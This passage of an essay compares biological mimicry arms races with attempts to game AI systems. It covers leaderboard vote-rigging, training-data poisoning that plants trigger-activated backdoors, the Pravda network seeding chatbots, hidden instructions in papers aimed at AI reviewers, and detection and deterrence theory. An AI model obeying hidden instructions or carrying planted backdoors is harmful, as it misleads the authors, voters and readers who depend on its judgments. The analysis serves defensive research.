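An AI model rated 5 points above its opponent is expected to win about 50.7% of the time. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 votes against equally rated opponents. Another 146 votes in its favour would raise its share to 50.7% and its rating by about 5 points, which could put it ahead of a close rival. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that rankings are similarly fragile on platforms that compare AI models on images, web design and search. Where a few votes decide the order, honest disagreement among voters could also change it.

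Both vote-rigging results come from simulations or past votes, not from attacks on the live site. Chatbot Arena's developers helped the first team add protections, which make an attack substantially more expensive, according to the team's analysis.

The best-documented distortion came from insiders. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) concludes that coordination among a few AI companies, together with site policies that favoured them, made the rankings unreliable. These companies built the models being ranked, so they are more like the schools in the usual examples of Goodhart's law than like mimics.

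### Planted training data

Developers train AI models partly on text from the public web, so anyone who publishes there may influence a model before it has any users. Planting text for this purpose is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison AI models of every size they trained. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If an attacker had needed to plant a fixed share of the data, the largest training set would have required about 43 times as many documents as the smallest.

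The same pattern held in fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller set of examples. Adding clean examples might even make matters worse, if the contrast with the planted ones helped the model learn exactly when the planted behaviour applies.

These experiments make poisoning look more feasible for an outsider, who could write a few hundred pages but not a fixed share of the web. But the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's filters without knowing which pages the developer would collect. The largest AI model in the study was also much smaller than today's leading ones. And a backdoor activated by an unusual trigger is different from a general change in an AI model's answers about a product or a war.

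### Does propaganda target chatbots?

The most disputed real case concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on sites that appear independent. A chatbot that treats agreement between sites as a sign of truth could count copies from one source as independent confirmation.

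In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called this "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots use. A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots.

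The network's small readership somewhat supports this view. The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. But automated copying takes little effort, so a publisher might produce thousands of unread articles without targeting chatbots.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. If reliable outlets have written little about a claim, a gap researchers call a data void, a chatbot that searches for the claim will find mainly the sites that spread it. The team asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, sending the questions from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

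The two audits conflict less than their figures of 33% and 5% suggest. NewsGuard started with false stories that it knew the network had spread, and it tested more chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues asked different questions and describe their audit as preliminary. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users get such answers.

A data void doesn't rule out seeding either, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about claims that nobody else covers. Lawfare takes a middle position, that some false answers are an unintended result of stories spreading widely while others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The chatbots' mistakes are an open failure, like a bee's first visits to an orchid, if the network would publish the same articles even if there were no chatbots, and a closed failure if it publishes them because chatbots repeat them.

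Chatbots' answers can't reveal the publisher's intention, but experiments could show what causes the false ones. Researchers could block the network's sites from a chatbot's search results and ask it the same questions. If the false answers disappeared, they came from the search and not from training. Researchers could also arrange for reliable outlets to cover a randomly chosen half of the neglected claims. If a data void is the main problem, the chatbot's answers on those claims should improve even though the propaganda is still online.

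### How much harm has anyone shown?

Hidden instructions in papers and court filings are in real use, as are the Pravda network's sites, but cases in which the manipulation changed a decision are much harder to find. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence that it affects which papers conferences officially accept. The handful of papers with hidden instructions that ICML accepted in 2025 might have been accepted anyway, as might the retracted journal article.

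The chatbot audits come closer, because the chatbots did give false answers. But those answers went to testers who already knew the claims were false. None of the studies described here traces a wrongly accepted paper, a bad purchase or a changed political opinion to an outsider's manipulation of an AI system.

That is weak evidence that harm is rare, because the manipulations that succeed are the hardest to detect. A reworded abstract looks like ordinary editing, and an author can delete hidden text once the review is over. Conferences could use the papers they already hold to measure how much hidden text changes an AI's advice. They would need to keep every submitted file and run AI reviews of the suspicious ones with and without the hidden text. They would still need to know which reviewers had used AI, and whether the people making the final decision had followed the AI's advice.

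## What do biological arms races imply for protecting AI proxies?

People who defend computers have looked to nature for ideas before. *Security* (2014) compares attacks on computer networks with how animals and plants attack and defend themselves, and notes that the two arms races run on very different time scales. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) includes mimicry among its examples from nature and likens attacks that flood a network with traffic to the varied members of a species. *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes* compares predators and prey with two AI models, one that produces fake images and one trained to tell them from real ones.

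A cell has to recognise particular molecules that bind to it, and many weakly binding molecules can interfere with its decision. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (2018) shows that this interference corresponds mathematically to simple attacks on image classifiers, in which small changes to a picture cause the system to mislabel it. John and colleagues likewise propose that a single mechanism underlies proxy failure in machine learning, economics and ecology.

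These works support a broad comparison between biology and AI. The four lessons below and the parallels between particular animals and AI systems are further inferences from the biology, so each needs evidence from AI.

### When is imitation worth the cost?

The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school. If a school used that number to select pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who can change their features before the Jury sees them. The parents are the outsiders here, as authors are when an AI reviews their work.

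Let x be a person's real features and c(x, x′) the cost of changing them to x′. Rejection is worth −1 and acceptance +1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. A person whom the rule would reject changes x to x′ if x′ would pass and

c(x, x′) < 2

An obvious defence is to raise the pass mark until imitation takes more effort than it is worth. Suppose an AI reviewer gives papers scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Before any rewording, good papers score above 60 and poor ones don't. Rewording takes 0.1 units of effort for each point it adds and doesn't improve the research. If acceptance is worth 2 units to an author, anyone who needs fewer than 20 extra points will reword to get them.

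| Pass mark | Poor papers accepted | Good papers that pass only after rewording | Good papers rejected | Average cost of reaching the mark for a good paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 70 | 17% | 25% | 0% | 0.125 |
| 80 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 1.125 |

A mark of 80 produces no wrong decisions, but half of the good papers pass only because their authors did work that added nothing to the research. At 90, the system also rejects a quarter of the good papers, because reaching the mark would take their authors at least as much effort as acceptance is worth.

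*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proved that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. As the pass mark rises, accuracy improves and then declines, while the burden on genuine cases never falls. The paper also showed that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. In the example, suppose that authors writing in a second language pay twice as much per point. They will add fewer than 10 points, so a pass mark of 80 excludes a quarter of their good papers but none of anyone else's.

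The choosy males in Lehtonen and Whitehead's model also lose genuine mates when they tighten their threshold. Unlike a female bee, who can't strengthen her scent whenever males become stricter, a good author can reword a paper when a rule tightens. A stricter rule can therefore mean extra work for people as well as more rejections.

Choosing features that are hard to fake can work better than raising the score needed to pass. A spammer who removes a link to malicious software from a message also removes the reason for sending it. Hardt and colleagues built a classifier that accounted for the effort and losses involved in faking features, and tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates of effort and losses were quite wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers modelled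 the spammers' responses, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have adapted.

### When does retraining settle down?

Operators often respond to imitation by retraining the system on newer data, and imitators then adapt to the retrained system. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed such loops, in which a prediction changes what it predicts.

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that define a rule, and D(θ) for the data people produce once that rule is in use. At each round, the operator looks for the rule with the smallest average loss, a measure of error, on the data that the previous rule produced. A rule is stable if retraining gives the same rule again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable rule if

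ε < γ / β

- ε is how strongly people react, measured as the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule.
- γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best rule for a given set of data.
- β is how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data change.

Each retraining changes the rule by at most εβ/γ times the previous change. If that ratio is below 1, the changes shrink towards zero. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if the reaction is too strong or the loss lacks the required shape.

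Suppose imitators raise their scores by half a point for every point the pass mark rises, and each retraining sets the new mark at 30 plus half the old one. With a squared-error loss, γ and β are equal, and ε is 0.5. A mark that starts at 40 rises to 50, 55 and 57.5, and the race settles as the mark approaches 60. If imitators instead added 1.2 points for every point the mark rose, the mark would go from 40 to 78 and then past 100, the highest possible score.

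In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, repeated retraining produces a cycle. To apply it to mimicry, we can suppose that a system's trust in a signal ranges from 0 to 1. If trust is at least ½, so many imitators use the signal that it becomes worthless, and retraining sets trust to 0. The imitators then leave, the signal becomes reliable again, and retraining sets trust to 1. Trust keeps alternating between 0 and 1, although holding it at ½ would give a smaller average error. The condition fails because a tiny change in trust around ½ changes the data drastically. Prinia egg colours may cycle for a related reason.

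Perdomo and colleagues also used real credit records from 18,357 people to simulate a lender. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. The lender's model settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants reacted weakly to it, but not when they reacted strongly.

An arms race can reach a stable outcome that is bad for the receiver. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable rule can be the worst one available, even when the data respond weakly enough to the deployed rule for retraining to converge. Similarly, male insects that stop trying to tell females from the flowers that mimic them have reached a stable outcome, but they continue to mate with the flowers.

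When people react strongly, better retraining methods can't always help the operator. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable rule can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for finding such an equilibrium.

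Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the operator choose at random among several rules. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, a random choice among the rules it has produced is approximately stable, however people react. In the trust example, the system could switch randomly between slightly more and slightly less than a half. Imitators would come and go, and retraining on the combined data would again give a trust level of about a half. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) is about reaching stability with few changes to the rule in use, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results for language models similar to those of the earlier work on stability.

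Orchids improve their scents over generations, and authors copy successful hidden instructions from one another. The basic theory leaves out these changes because it assumes that the same rule always produces the same data. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every rule used so far. Even then, stability means only that no other single rule would do better on the resulting data, which may contain many successful imitations.

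### Does cheap imitation last?

The biology suggests that exploitation will last where imitation takes little effort and rejecting a genuine signal does a lot of harm. Persuasive rewording meets both conditions, because an author can do it in minutes and a conference that rejected well-written papers would lose many good ones.

Hidden instructions take just as little effort, but a conference loses little by rejecting them because honest authors rarely have a reason to hide text. The lesson therefore implies that hidden instructions will disappear sooner than flattering prose. Organisers have been able to declare hidden instructions misconduct, which they could hardly do with flattering prose. But even an easily rejected imitation can survive if nobody looks for it. Hidden instructions still reached a published journal article in October 2026, more than a year after *Nikkei Asia* exposed the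 practice.

The policy became riskier for honest authors when conferences began to hide text themselves, and one reviewer wrongly rejected a NeurIPS paper as a result. A defence can therefore increase the harm from false rejections by making genuine cases look more like imitations.

Spam has tested this lesson for longer than AI reviewing has. Sending a message costs almost nothing, and a filter that deletes real messages harms its users. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes how designers developed software to recognise spam images, and includes examples that spammers had altered to obscure their content. The persistence of spam fits the lesson, but these two conditions may not be the only reason spam persists.

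### Can a system tolerate a little exploitation?

Reed warblers in Britain do well to accept most eggs because few nests contain a cuckoo egg. An AI proxy might also remain useful if imitation is rare. In 2026, ICML caught about 1% of its reviews breaking its ban on AI, and it could still use the rest.

Removing every imitation may not be desirable. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, modelled a firm that can check some of the claims people make about themselves. Checks are expensive, and some people have less to lose than others if the firm catches them. If the firm checks everyone at the same rate, the best rate for the firm may therefore deter only some people from cheating.

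This lesson fails for leaderboards. In Min and colleagues' experiments, rigged votes could raise an AI model's rank even when they made up less than 0.06% of the total. A rare hoverfly deceives only the few birds that meet it, since each bird decides for itself, but a leaderboard combines votes into one ranking, so a few dishonest voters can mislead everyone who reads it.

A few hundred planted documents can likewise create a backdoor in an AI model, even when they are a tiny fraction of the training data. The rest of the data could still be useful, just as most of a leaderboard's order could stay the same despite a few rigged votes. The proportion of fakes is therefore a poor measure of harm when many people depend on one ranking or one model.

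### Do varied or secret checks work better?

The phrases that ICML hid in papers in 2026 closely resembled the prinia's egg signatures. There were about 14 billion possible pairs of phrases, so a reviewer who had seen the pair in one paper learned nothing about the pair in the next.

The test worked even though its method was public, but a reviewer who found the hidden text could delete it before uploading the paper, a weakness that egg signatures lack. The test also identified reviewers who used AI, not papers with false claims. A prinia can recognise her own eggs by their signatures, but good research has no equivalent signature for an AI reviewer to check.

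Keeping one fixed rule secret is less promising. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information can leak and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. Anonymity gave Chatbot Arena little protection in experiments, and Gal's rewording attack worked without the attacker knowing which AI model would review the paper.

A compromise is to reveal several possible rules but keep secret which one will be used. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a job interview that will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants who are weak in one area have to prepare for both, which may be too much work, while those who are good at both lose little.

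In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, people change their features only if the change would pass every possible rule. Adding possible rules therefore discourages imitation, but it also makes genuine people work harder to be sure of passing. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that an intermediate amount of ambiguity is best.

The conclusion depends on people avoiding gambles, and spammers have little reason to avoid them. An imitation that passes only one of two equally likely rules will succeed half the time. Someone who can make a thousand attempts for almost nothing will accept those odds. Ambiguity about the rule should therefore work better against job applicants, who get one interview, than against people who can produce web pages automatically.

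### Does a later check help?

Superb fairy-wrens abandon a cuckoo chick only after losing their own brood, and defences for AI systems can also come too late to prevent harm. In 2025, ICML found hidden instructions in papers so close to the conference that it let the papers stand. Taylor & Francis could retract the article it had published, but only after people had time to read it.

A later check can deter imitation as well as repair the damage. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's examples, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about his assets at a cost of 0.2. Lying saves 0.4. If the lender catches him, he loses 2, because he forfeits an acceptance worth 1 and pays a penalty of 1. He has no reason to lie once

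p × 2 ≥ 0.4

where p is the chance that the lender catches him. A 5% chance is too low, but 20% is enough. The lender can then make use of information that would be too easy to fake without the check.

Several checks in a row can further change how improving compares with cheating. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models people who face gradually harder tests and can either improve or cheat at each one. Improvement carries over to later tests, apart from some loss of skill, whereas cheating affects only the current test.

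Suppose each test requires 10 points, and each point takes 2 units of effort to fake or 3 to earn through real improvement. For one test, cheating takes less effort, 20 units against 30. But if people keep 90% of what they learn, an honest candidate needs to regain only 1 point before each later test, while a cheat has to fake all 10 again. Over two tests the honest candidate spends 33 units and the cheat 40, and over five tests they spend 42 and 100. In Huang and colleagues' model, a well-designed series of tests can likewise make honesty the better long-term policy, but a badly designed one lets completely unqualified people reach high levels.

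The advantage disappears if the same imitation also works on other proxies. An author can hide an instruction once and reach every AI reviewer that reads the paper. A second reviewer that relies on the same wording adds little protection, but one that reruns the paper's analysis uses different evidence. Fairy-wrens also use different evidence when they judge the chick instead of the egg.

### Where the comparison breaks down

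Unlike a prinia, which can't prepare an egg pattern for next year's forgeries, designers can try to anticipate attacks, which *Wild Patterns* calls proactive security. They can also change the rule for every user at once. Both abilities favour the defender if someone acts on warnings of an attack. Narayanan had demonstrated the danger of hidden text about two years before ICML found such text in accepted papers. But rapid changes to the rule can create the kind of cycle Perdomo and colleagues describe, and they make more work for honest people who had adapted to the old rule.

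Attackers can plan too. An orchid with a less attractive scent leaves fewer offspring, but an author can ask a chatbot to judge fifty versions of an abstract and submit only the best, so the failed versions do the author no harm. This gives attackers an advantage wherever they can practise on the system or a similar one. Designers can rehearse as well, but they have to prepare for many possible attacks because an attacker needs only one that works.

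Copies of an AI model share its weaknesses. Male bees vary, so a new scent may attract some and not others, whereas an instruction that fools one copy of a chatbot will often fool the rest. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* adds that attacks on one image classifier often work on others. Attackers therefore benefit when many people use the same few AI models. But uniformity also helps defenders, because once they find a solution they can update every copy without waiting for resistant individuals to reproduce.

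The company that operates an AI proxy may have little reason to prevent exploitation if its users bear the losses. A male wasp that mates with an orchid loses his own sperm, so selection favours wasps that avoid the mistake. But when a shopping agent buys a poor product, the shopper loses money and the company may lose nothing, so exploitation could persist even where a better defence would be cheap. Operators can also make their rules too strict when genuine people bear the harm. In Milli and colleagues' model, the institution gains accuracy by raising its pass mark, while the applicants do the extra work. If operators had to pay for defences that were too weak or too strict, they would be more like the wasp, which bears the loss from its own mistakes.

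People can also punish imitators after the fact, which a bird fooled by a hoverfly cannot do. A fine or a ban makes imitation less rewarding without burdening honest signallers, so it favours the defender. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, its effect depends on the probability of detection multiplied by the cheat's loss, so a 20% chance of losing 2 units deters as much as a 2% chance of losing 20.

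Those policies aren't equally good for honest people, because checks sometimes accuse the innocent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checking. ICML imposed a heavy penalty in 2026, but its organisers first checked each case by hand.

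Punishment deters imitators only if they are within reach and have enough to lose. The plaintiff who hid instructions in court filings kept doing so after the court caught him, and a conference cannot enforce its rules against a network of websites in Moscow.
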